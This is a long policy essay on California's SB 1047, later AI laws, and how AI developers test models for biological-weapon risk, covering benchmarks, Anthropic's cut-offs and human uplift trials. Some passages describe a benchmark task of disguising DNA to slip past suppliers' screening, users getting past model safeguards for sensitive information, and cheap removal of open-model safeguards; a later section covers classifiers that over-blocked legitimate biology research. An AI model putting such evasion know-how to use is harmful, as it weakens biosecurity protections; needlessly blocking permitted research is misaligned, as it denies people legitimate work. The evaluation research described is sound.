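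The Assembly committee expected that the bill's compute trigger might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It wrote that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless" and that a model trained with a tenth of that computation might one day be able to cause critical harm. Yet the committee abolished the exemption, which was the only way a developer could escape the bill's duties by showing that its large model was harmless. It reasoned that exempting some models above the threshold made little sense because the bill was based on the assumption that such models were inherently risky. The committee was treating compute as evidence of danger, which Hooker disputed.

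Newsom was more worried that the bill would miss dangerous models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This objection supports covering more models or finding a better way to select them, but it gives little reason to exempt the largest ones.

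His warning also fits the final text better than the February one. The February bill covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, however little computation it had used. That clause was gone by June, so a small general-purpose model that performed as well as the largest ones would have come under the February text but not the final one. A narrow biology model would probably have escaped both, since the benchmarks measured general ability.

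The cost threshold created another gap. If computing became cheap enough to train a model with 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million, the bill would not cover that model, even if models of that size had proved dangerous. The committee recognised that only new legislation could close this gap. The final text required a state agency to update the compute figures every year from 2027, but the agency could not lower the cost threshold. A threshold based on compute alone, however, could cover more models than a small regulator could examine closely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

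The compute objection therefore holds against the trigger in both texts, and more strongly against the final one. It does not show that the ban on risky releases was arbitrary, because that ban depended on assessed risk, not compute.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. That is true of every version, because the bill regulated models, not their uses. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers build unsafe systems, there is no way to enforce rules on how people use them.

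### Known facts and missing standards

Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, still opposed the bill after reading the August amendments. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that public policy should react to "known facts" and not to anyone's "reckons" about a technology whose course was radically uncertain. He allowed that AI might become so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing would be wildly irresponsible, and wrote that a bill like this would then be among the mildest available responses. He didn't think AI was that dangerous yet, and he wanted supporters to meet a high burden of proof.

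No redrafting could have satisfied him, because he objected to the lack of evidence of danger, and every version imposed duties without any such evidence. His complaint was largely fair as a description of what people knew in the summer of 2024. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Anthropic gave the bill measured support, citing work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts that suggested serious misuse was possible "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". This was still a forecast, though an informed one. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to commit the harms listed in the bill, which shows that attackers exist but not that AI models help them.

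How much proof supporters owed depends on how likely the harm must be for precautions to be worth their cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing and safeguards for one model cost $10 million and prevent a fifth of the expected harm. If the harm is $500 million, the least damage the bill counted, the precautions are worth their cost only when the chance of harm is above 10%. If the harm is $100 billion, any chance above 0.05% is enough. Ball's demand for facts is therefore reasonable for the least serious harms on the bill's list, but much less so for a weapon that could kill thousands.

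His objection is strongest against a February provision that barred developers from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. There would have been no model to test before training, so the decision would have rested almost entirely on guesses. The final text left out that provision and restricted use and release, after the developer had carried out an assessment.

Newsom took a position between Ball's and Wiener's. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The bill he vetoed would have produced some of the evidence he wanted, since it required developers to record their tests in enough detail to repeat them, publish redacted safety protocols and hire auditors every year.

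Ball also argued that the bill imposed safety standards that "simply do not exist". Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, made the same complaint in a letter to lawmakers, which the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to "premature requirements" based on underdeveloped science.

This complaint was sound against the February text. A developer without a safety determination had to implement all "covered guidance", which included the testing procedures of comparable developers and any guidance the new Division issued. The final August text only required developers to *consider* best practices and official guidance. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton School professor who defended the bill in Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, conceded that the duty to follow "all covered guidance" left some uncertainty. He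 didn't need to concede this, because the August text, which he was otherwise describing, no longer contained that duty.

The critics' worry about intuition still applies to the final bill's reasonable-care standard, because the bill left courts to decide what that standard required. Brookings answered that the standard has hundreds of years of precedent behind it and that ordinary negligence law already applied it to AI developers, but precedents about careful drivers and doctors don't establish which virology score should have stopped a release. Under the final text, courts were to consider, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of its peers. If the whole industry sets its thresholds ad hoc, as Anterola and colleagues found, a developer with unvalidated cut-offs could look careful because its peers' cut-offs were unvalidated too.

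One of Ball's examples does not fit the bill's final text. He noted that users could trick nearly any model into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and he treated the instructions themselves as a critical harm. Under the final text, the resulting attacks had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage to count as a critical harm. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

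### Certifying a model before it exists

The tech industry group Chamber of Progress objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they tested it. Testing is supposed to uncover problems, it argued, so a company could not honestly vouch for a model in advance. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had made the safety determination.

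These groups had found a real flaw in the versions they read. To be exempt from the bill's main duties before training a model, a developer had to predict how that model would behave. Under the February version, it could qualify if it expected the model to score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than another model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The developer would have been using a forecast of general benchmark scores as evidence about specific dangers. Even the Assembly committee, which backed the bill, called the arrangement confusing.

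However, the bill did not create this catch-22, because a developer that could not certify its model could train it under the protective duties, test it afterwards and make the determination then. A separate rule, which applied only to models without a determination, barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. The Chamber of Progress also left out a qualification in the spring wording, which required developers to provide *reasonable assurance* that a model had no hazardous capability. By June the bill defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty".

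Brookings used that definition to argue that opponents misrepresented the bill when they said developers had to prove their models safe. This is a good reply for the spring and early summer versions, but a weaker one for the February version, which required developers to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. That requirement still fell short of proof, though it was closer to what opponents described.

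The Chamber of Progress warned that developers who failed to foresee every misuse could face perjury charges and up to four years in prison. Brookings pointed out that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false as true, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified under any version of the bill. The text before August could have exposed a developer who lied to the state about a model's dangers to prosecution, though Brookings doubted that removing the perjury clause made much practical difference.

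The complaint about certifying before testing is therefore valid for the early exemption but does not apply to the final text. By August the bill no longer included the exemption, and developers had to carry out the required assessment after training and before release.

### Open weights and other people's changes

A more lasting complaint came from open-weight developers, who feared being held responsible for other people's changes to their models. Part of the dispute was over the requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that nobody would build on an open model that its developer might have to switch off.

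The February text gave her side good grounds for concern. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all copies on machines "within custody, control, or possession of a person", without limiting this to the developer. This wording does not clearly require developer control, although Brookings maintained that earlier versions had done so unambiguously. In June, legislators limited the duty for copies and modified versions to those the developer controlled, but they did not add that limit to the words "a covered model" until August. The shutdown objection is sound against the February text, arguable against the June text and wrong against the final one.

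The final text barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it *or a derivative of it* would cause or materially enable critical harm. It also required them to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Werbach wrote that Meta would be responsible for its own large open model "but not for versions run by others". That was true of shutdown but not of the decision to release. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, and Ball, who opposed it, both understood that the original developer could remain responsible for versions fine-tuned by others.

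According to Mowshowitz, responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a model once they had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning and used enough computation. The Assembly committee had already shown that a compute threshold fits fine-tuning poorly. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. It also cited OpenAI guidance suggesting that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone could therefore alter a model using about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used, and remain far below the threshold.

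Brookings reached a similar conclusion while defending the bill. It noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find that releasing a dangerous model openly was not reasonable care. Ball objected to the yearly statement to the attorney general, in which developers had to assess how their protocols might fall short. He expected that open-weight developers would have to admit every year that their models were less secure, and that opponents would use the admission against them.

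No version required developers to guarantee what other people would do. But both the February and final texts would have made it harder to release a very capable open-weight model than to offer the same model as a filtered service, so the objection is sound on that point. The extra burden was not arbitrary in the sense of ignoring risk, because a developer can't recall published weights. Whether it would have been excessive depends on the model's marginal risk. The final text partly accounted for this by excluding harms from publicly available information, but the exclusion didn't cover work that a model did itself.

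### What later laws kept

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that acting early on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence might leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce. Legislators responded by asking developers for information and leaving release decisions to them.

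SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the trigger of 10²⁶ operations and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, as well as summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on misleading claims. Under SB 53, a bad test result cannot block a release, but a company could break the law by hiding the result or ignoring its own published framework.

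New York's legislature at first kept more of SB 1047. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. A bad result could therefore have stopped a release, although the bill, like SB 1047, set no fixed score. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. These replaced the ban with duties to publish frameworks and assessments and to report incidents.

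Members of Congress have since moved back towards blocking releases. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and its duties varied with the developer's size. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

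A test result could therefore stop a release under any of the three bills, but the default differs. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the tests were inconclusive, the model would presumably stay off the market until the developer satisfied the regulator. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and the government would have to decide to intervene, so inconclusive tests would more often leave the developer free to release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give officials better evidence than a developer's own summary. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

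All three proposals leave the new regulator to decide which evaluations count. Under SB 1047, developers would have chosen the tests, and a California court might eventually have decided whether their choices were reasonable. A regulator in the Commerce Department would normally have to meet the Administrative Procedure Act's standard, unless Congress wrote an exception. If it blocked a model because of a virology score and the developer sued, it would have to explain why it trusted the test and why it chose that cut-off. Developers who make the same decisions under SB 53 have to publish their approach, but no court reviews whether their cut-offs make sense.

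## Biology tests run by developers: what the scores show and how the cut-offs were set

Anthropic's cut-offs are the easiest for outsiders to examine. For most of its biology tests, the company published the score that would count as a warning. Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies in June 2025 and counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no public information about biology testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

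### How the common tests work

The simplest test is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. A harmless question in the same style would be "Which enzyme copies RNA into DNA?" Ho and Berg thought many of the real questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because the makers wanted to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to measure laboratory skill. WMDP covers the background knowledge an attacker would need for planning.

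ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench test set from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. A question might describe the standard way to get new DNA into harmless laboratory bacteria, but say to warm them for an hour instead of under a minute, then ask the model why nothing grew. This imitates the situation of someone who has followed written instructions and whose experiment has failed.

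SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test around practical knowledge that virologists pick up in the lab. A harmless item might describe a student who grows a virus that infects only bacteria and expects clear spots on the dish but sees none. The model gets a photograph of the dish and a list of statements about possible causes, and has to pick out the true ones. In the version Anthropic uses, an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. With five statements, a guesser would succeed about once in 32 tries, so the expert virologists' average of 22.1% is well above chance. Cai (2025) points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the test imitates troubleshooting in only a single exchange. A beginner with a failing experiment might have to go back and forth with the model for weeks.

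The fourth test, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), has the model do some of the work. It gives three tasks to AI agents, meaning models that can run code and use other software. The agents must design DNA fragments that would join into a longer sequence, disguise fragments so that DNA suppliers' safety screening would miss them, and write a program for a laboratory robot. In the robot task, which is the harmless one, the program has to move the right volumes of liquid between the right tubes and hold them at the right temperature. An automatic grader checks each of these.

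Every model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. The experts were biologists with a doctorate or similar experience. They had up to five hours per task and averaged between 20% and 33%, which is a fairly low bar. Only nine to 13 people attempted each task, for $200 apiece, and some of their errors were in programming, not biology. The models did worst at evading screening, for which no published recipe exists. GPT-5.4 and two recent Claude models refused that task every time, so the test does not measure what they could do for a user who got past the refusals.

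Liu and colleagues also compared test performance with a physical result, which is rare for such tests. They had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot to assemble DNA with a commercial kit. A human assistant loaded each program and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the correct DNA, a better success rate than in simulation. Three runs with a harmless kit can't show that the score predicts an attack, but they do show that this task measures a skill that works outside the computer.

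None of the four tests covers a person's manual skill, access to a laboratory or the release of a pathogen. ABC-Bench comes closest to covering materials, because two of its tasks concern DNA that somebody would have to order. It also uses a robot, which would replace some of the manual work for anyone who had one. Ho and Berg think critics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists don't single it out above the other obstacles. They take the need for equipment more seriously. Virologists describe the necessary laboratories as expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed, though many people already have access to one.

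### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that had reached the company's weapons threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Nobody had shown Opus 4 to be dangerous when Anthropic applied these safeguards to it, and the company did not claim otherwise. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them and might remove them if later tests put the model below the threshold.

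The restriction was also mild enough that even a small chance of harm could justify it. Anthropic released the model to the public with classifiers that blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content. It also used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the weights. It expected moderate extra computing costs and an occasional blocked question from a legitimate user.

Anthropic tested a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and released it without ASL-3 safeguards. The table compares the two models on the ASL-3 tests, using figures from the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the models.

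| Test | Cut-off | Published basis for the cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Uplift up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | A "threat analysis" that Anthropic did not publish | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | None | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Expert virologists' average | Above | Above |
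| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | Experts' answers, with no reason given for 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA screening | One workable design that several screening methods miss | Success at the task itself | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human scores | Three of four | Close on three |

A seventh test had no numerical cut-off. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models for three days, then judged whether releasing them without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

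The cut-offs did not decide which model got the safeguards. In the planning trial, Opus 4 scored 2.53, below the 2.8 limit that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company concluded that this was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Sonnet 4 beat the virologists' average and scored above 50% on both long tasks. Anthropic therefore could not rule out the danger on those two tests either, but it applied the safeguards only to Opus 4.

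There were reasons to treat Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Opus 4 did clearly better in the planning trial and on the long tasks, and the Deloitte specialists saw substantially increased risk in parts of the weapons pathway with Opus 4 but not with Sonnet 4. These tests could therefore rank the two models, which an uninformative test could not do. The knowledge questions did not separate them, since both scored 17 while two older Claude models scored 18, and Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. But a ranking doesn't show how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Anthropic also gave no rule for combining the seven results into one decision, so somebody had to judge how much each should count. The objection that thresholds encode intuitions applies more strongly to that unpublished weighing than to any single number in the table.

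### Five times what?

The planning trial's cut-offs look the most scientific because the trial measures uplift directly. Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic reported a trial of this kind. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had Claude. Deloitte marked the plans, and the average score was 25% for the internet-only group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4.

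Ho and Berg noticed that the upper cut-off, fivefold uplift, may be impossible to reach, because five times 25% is 125%. If the highest possible score is 100%, the most uplift any model could show is fourfold, which is below the level that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. The cut-off makes sense if plans can score above 100%, but the system card doesn't give the range of possible scores.

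Anthropic offered an alternative upper cut-off, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining it. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the Opus 4 group would have needed an impossible score of 105%. If it means a score of 80% for the people using the model, the group could have reached it, but with an uplift of only 3.2, well below the other cut-off of five.

The lower line of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which is possible, but the ratio is very sensitive to the comparison group's score. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have put Opus 4 exactly on the line. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. The ratio also depends on how strict the marking is. If a more generous scheme gave the internet-only group 40%, even perfect plans from everyone using a model would give an uplift of only 2.5, which is below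 the line, and Anthropic would have to call any model acceptable.

To derive a cut-off properly, a developer would estimate how many people are likely to attempt an attack and their chance of success without AI, decide how large an increase in expected deaths is tolerable, and then calculate the uplift that would produce it. Anthropic may have done something like this, since it refers to a threat analysis and to a "probabilistic model" that connects test results to real attacks. But it also said it was not sure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world, and that text-based trials are much weaker stand-ins than physical ones. It kept a similar cut-off for the text-based trial and called this the conservative choice. That description is reasonable, because a plan on paper is easier to improve than a weapon, but it doesn't explain why the cut-off is 2.8.

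The cut-offs at human level have a different kind of published basis. The 22.1% figure is the score of the virologists SecureBio recruited, and a developer can't easily change it to suit a product. But SecureBio could have got a different figure by recruiting stronger or weaker virologists, and nobody has shown that risk rises sharply at expert level. The screening test has the most natural cut-off in the table, because a model that completes the task has shown the ability being tested. Still, no cut-off in the table has a public calculation connecting it to a probability of harm. For Opus 4, the critics' premise about intuition is correct as far as anyone outside the company can check.

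### What secrecy excuses

Anthropic withholds some of its biology thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish. Part of this secrecy is justified, because the marking scheme for a bioweapon plan is close to a list of what a good plan contains, and a published set of dangerous questions would end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

Much of the missing information, such as the maximum score in the planning trial and the definition of raw uplift, would not help anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg make the same complaint about missing information on the qualifications of the people who question the models and on how hard testers tried to draw out a model's full ability. Developers could publish the derivation itself with its most sensitive inputs left out or given as ranges.

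Trusted outsiders can privately check what developers don't publish. Anthropic said in 2025 that it shared its complete assessment with its testing partners. SecureBio recommends this kind of access as a partial remedy, but such partners don't usually publish a verdict on the cut-offs. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic must note each redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason. The policy requires full outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model capable of automating AI research. Reaching only a biology threshold doesn't trigger this requirement, though the trust that oversees Anthropic can ask for a review at any time.

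Secrecy could just as easily hide a threshold that is too lax as one that is too strict. Ho and Berg point out that companies have a reason to test too gently or report too little, because a worrying result means extra work and unhappy customers.

### The sceptics' case in 2024, and what came after

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the fullest version of the critics' argument about biology in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. The group included researchers from Cohere, Mistral AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several universities. One of them, Sara Hooker, had criticised compute thresholds that summer. They examined whether chatbots might help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological tools might help them design a worse pathogen. They concluded that the evidence for both was immature or speculative, and that the models of the time posed no immediate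 risk.

On chatbots, they compared four studies:

| Study | Participants | Compared with internet access? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9–12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
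| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

The table supports Peppin and colleagues' complaint about the quality of the studies. The only study with an alarming result lacked an internet comparison, and the other three all involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. The table gives less support to their stronger claim that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk, since a study can miss a real effect. They also summarised every study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase, although by their own account the significance of Anthropic's result was unclear.

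They recommended that researchers analyse the whole chain from idea to release instead of biological knowledge alone, and concentrate on models built or adapted for biology. They also recommended that policymakers work towards precise accounts of how AI leads to physical harm, using well-controlled experiments, before relying on or mandating tests that lack validity.

The first recommendation has held up well, but developers have only partly followed it. Liu and colleagues adopted the principle that tests should together cover a path to harm, but acknowledged that their three tasks leave out some steps. The second looks weaker now. General-purpose models with ordinary software tools beat human experts on ABC-Bench, and Cai reports that such models also make specialist tools like the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold easier to use. The two dangers that Peppin and colleagues considered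 separately now partly overlap. On the third, researchers have since run larger and better controlled trials, some in real laboratories, but the dependence on one contractor has continued. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024, and for the Opus 4 tests it marked the planning trial, wrote the 33 knowledge questions, helped develop the long virology tasks and supplied the specialists who questioned the model. Anything Deloitte overlooked could therefore affect four of the seven results.

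There are also more signs that people are trying to use AI models for biological weapons work. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). If so, developers are guarding against real users. This doesn't show whether the models gave those scientists anything they didn't already have.

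SecureBio answers critics of this kind mostly on grounds of cost and time. It compares tests on a computer to laboratory experiments on cells in drug research, which are worse evidence than clinical trials but cheap enough to repeat. A developer can run the same benchmark on every new model and see what changed. SecureBio argues that people who dismiss such tests altogether are asking for better evidence than the field can afford to produce as fast as companies release models, and that they rarely consider the downsides of waiting for it.

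That is a good defence of testing, but it doesn't justify the cut-offs. SecureBio expects that usefulness may jump suddenly once models pass some level of ability, as it did with coding agents, and thinks it hard and "maybe impossible" to say in advance where that level lies in biology. This is less of a problem for Ho and Berg's defence of the Opus 4 decision, which doesn't require the cut-off to be in the right place, only that the tests cover enough of the steps in making a weapon to keep the danger plausible.

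### When every model passes

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so highly that it no longer separates them. By mid-2025 this had happened to WMDP and most of LAB-Bench. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test an exception because models were still far from a perfect score. But what matters to a developer trying to rule out a danger is whether a model passes the cut-off, and Anthropic called the test saturated because even an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had scored above the experts' average.

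A test can help rule out danger only while models can still fail it. In the earlier invented example, 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones scored highly, so a low score cut the odds of danger to a seventh of what they were before the test, and a high score tripled them. If general ability improved until 98% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones scored highly, a low score would cut the odds only to two fifths, and hardly any model would get one. A high score would raise the odds by about 3%.

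Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold. Under a rule like this, once models saturate the tests, a developer can no longer show that, and every later model would need safeguards, including any that were harmless. The restriction would then result more from the shortage of hard tests than from anything particular to the model. A developer can avoid this by building harder tests, and SecureBio notes that a benchmark usually lasts a few generations of models before it needs replacing.

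Scores have kept rising. Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the virology test, about two and a half times the experts' average, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model. It got 81% and 94% on the long virology tasks, both above the old 80% cut-off for ruling in a danger.

### Thresholds and blocked research in 2026

Anthropic has since stopped centring its policy on fixed safety levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a consensus threshold based on how much a model helps non-experts create biological threats. The Forum warns that information alone may not be enough to overcome the practical obstacles, so it wants developers to treat the threshold mainly as a reason to assess further or add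 safeguards. Anthropic treated its cut-offs for Opus 4 in roughly the same way.

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has two biological and chemical thresholds. The lower still concerns people with basic technical training. The higher concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. At either threshold, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This removes the false precision of numbers like 2.8, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether an argument was strong enough than whether a score was above a cut-off.

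Anthropic also shifted the burden of proof between the two thresholds. In 2025 it restricted Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, reports that Anthropic judged Mythos Preview not to have crossed the higher threshold, citing weaknesses such as over-complicated experimental designs and trouble telling workable plans from unworkable ones. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this asymmetry. It argues that evaluators can conclude a model has crossed only with evidence that it comes close to developing a weapon from start to finish, which they can't ethically test, but need much less evidence to conclude that it hasn't. The judgement about the higher threshold may have made little practical difference. According to gentic.news, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to have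 reached only the lower threshold but deployed protections for both.

The drawbacks are easiest to see with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", Fortune (2026) reported. In August the company retrained the biology classifier, and diverted requests fell by about 85% in its own tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which announced the change, says capability assessments show that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious user. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic had made about Opus 4, but the announcement gives no scores.

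By Anthropic's later standard, most of the blocking at launch was unnecessary. The company had expected this. It argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter, and that a broad block gave everyone outside biology the model sooner. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, but it depends on the filter improving quickly. Even if the tests were right about Fable 5, a capability threshold does not determine whether to block a narrow set of weapons questions or nearly all of biology.

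The restrictions still affect some legitimate research. After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These requests are hard to sort because harmless and harmful work overlap. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A verification programme gives life scientists looser safeguards on other Claude models, but Anthropic still switches models automatically on Fable 5.2 and says it plans to consider wider access for biology research. Its August post gives the 85% reduction without the number of requests behind it, so outsiders cannot work out how much legitimate research the block has delayed.

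## Controlled trials: does AI help people do dangerous biology?

A model's high score on a biology test is a better warning of danger if people who use the model do better than people without it at the tasks the test is meant to represent. Since 2024, researchers have measured this effect, called uplift, in controlled trials using attack plans, test questions, laboratory protocols and real experiments with harmless materials.

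### Attack plans

The 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI, which Peppin and colleagues reviewed, found no statistically significant gain from AI compared with the internet alone. Those results are now mostly of historical interest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) dates RAND's models to the summer of 2023.

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning trial with a model not yet on the market. Of their 527 participants, 139 worked on biology. These 139 had each passed at least one college course in the life sciences but had no degree in the field. They had six hours to plan an attack by a lone person with $7,500. One group used only the internet, another also had the model, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model in a second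 session. Experts who did not know which plans involved AI graded every step. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers set strict conditions for calling an improvement material. It had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they revised an earlier plan. A model that helped only with first drafts would not have met these conditions. The procedure still produced an alarming result for radiological weapons. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and the model passed a retest.

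The trial also tied its cut-offs to real events, which Anthropic did not do in its published cut-offs for Claude Opus 4. Gupta and colleagues looked up 89 known biological plots. Someone used an agent in 23 of them, so the researchers set the cut-off for a plan's chance of delivering a weapon at 26%. None of the plots caused 100 casualties, but four caused at least ten, so they set the cut-off for mass casualties at 4%. Scientific experts put the average chance of mass casualties from the AI-assisted plans at 2.6%, which is below the cut-off. Specialists in terrorist operations read the same plans and put it at 19.6%, almost five times the cut-off. The researchers used the lower figure. The higher one would have put biology over the cut-off, so the result depended on which experts they relied on.

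### Test questions and protocols

Beginners gain far more from AI when the task is to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight test sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four test sets for which the researchers had expert scores. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

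The results on the written tests come from ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it. Alternating removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but ten people are weak evidence of what beginners in general would do. The other 47 participants had programming experience and typically did one coding task each. The comparison with experts is also uneven, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

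Zhang and colleagues measured how much using a model raised beginners' scores on the hazard proxies themselves. They showed that consulting a model can help beginners answer virology questions, which must be true for the model's own scores to be relevant to novice attackers. But models working alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them, so a developer that treats a model's score as a measure of what a beginner could do with it will tend to overestimate the beginner's ability, even on written questions.

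Anthropic ran a trial with much better trained people in 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of 6 people with only the internet.

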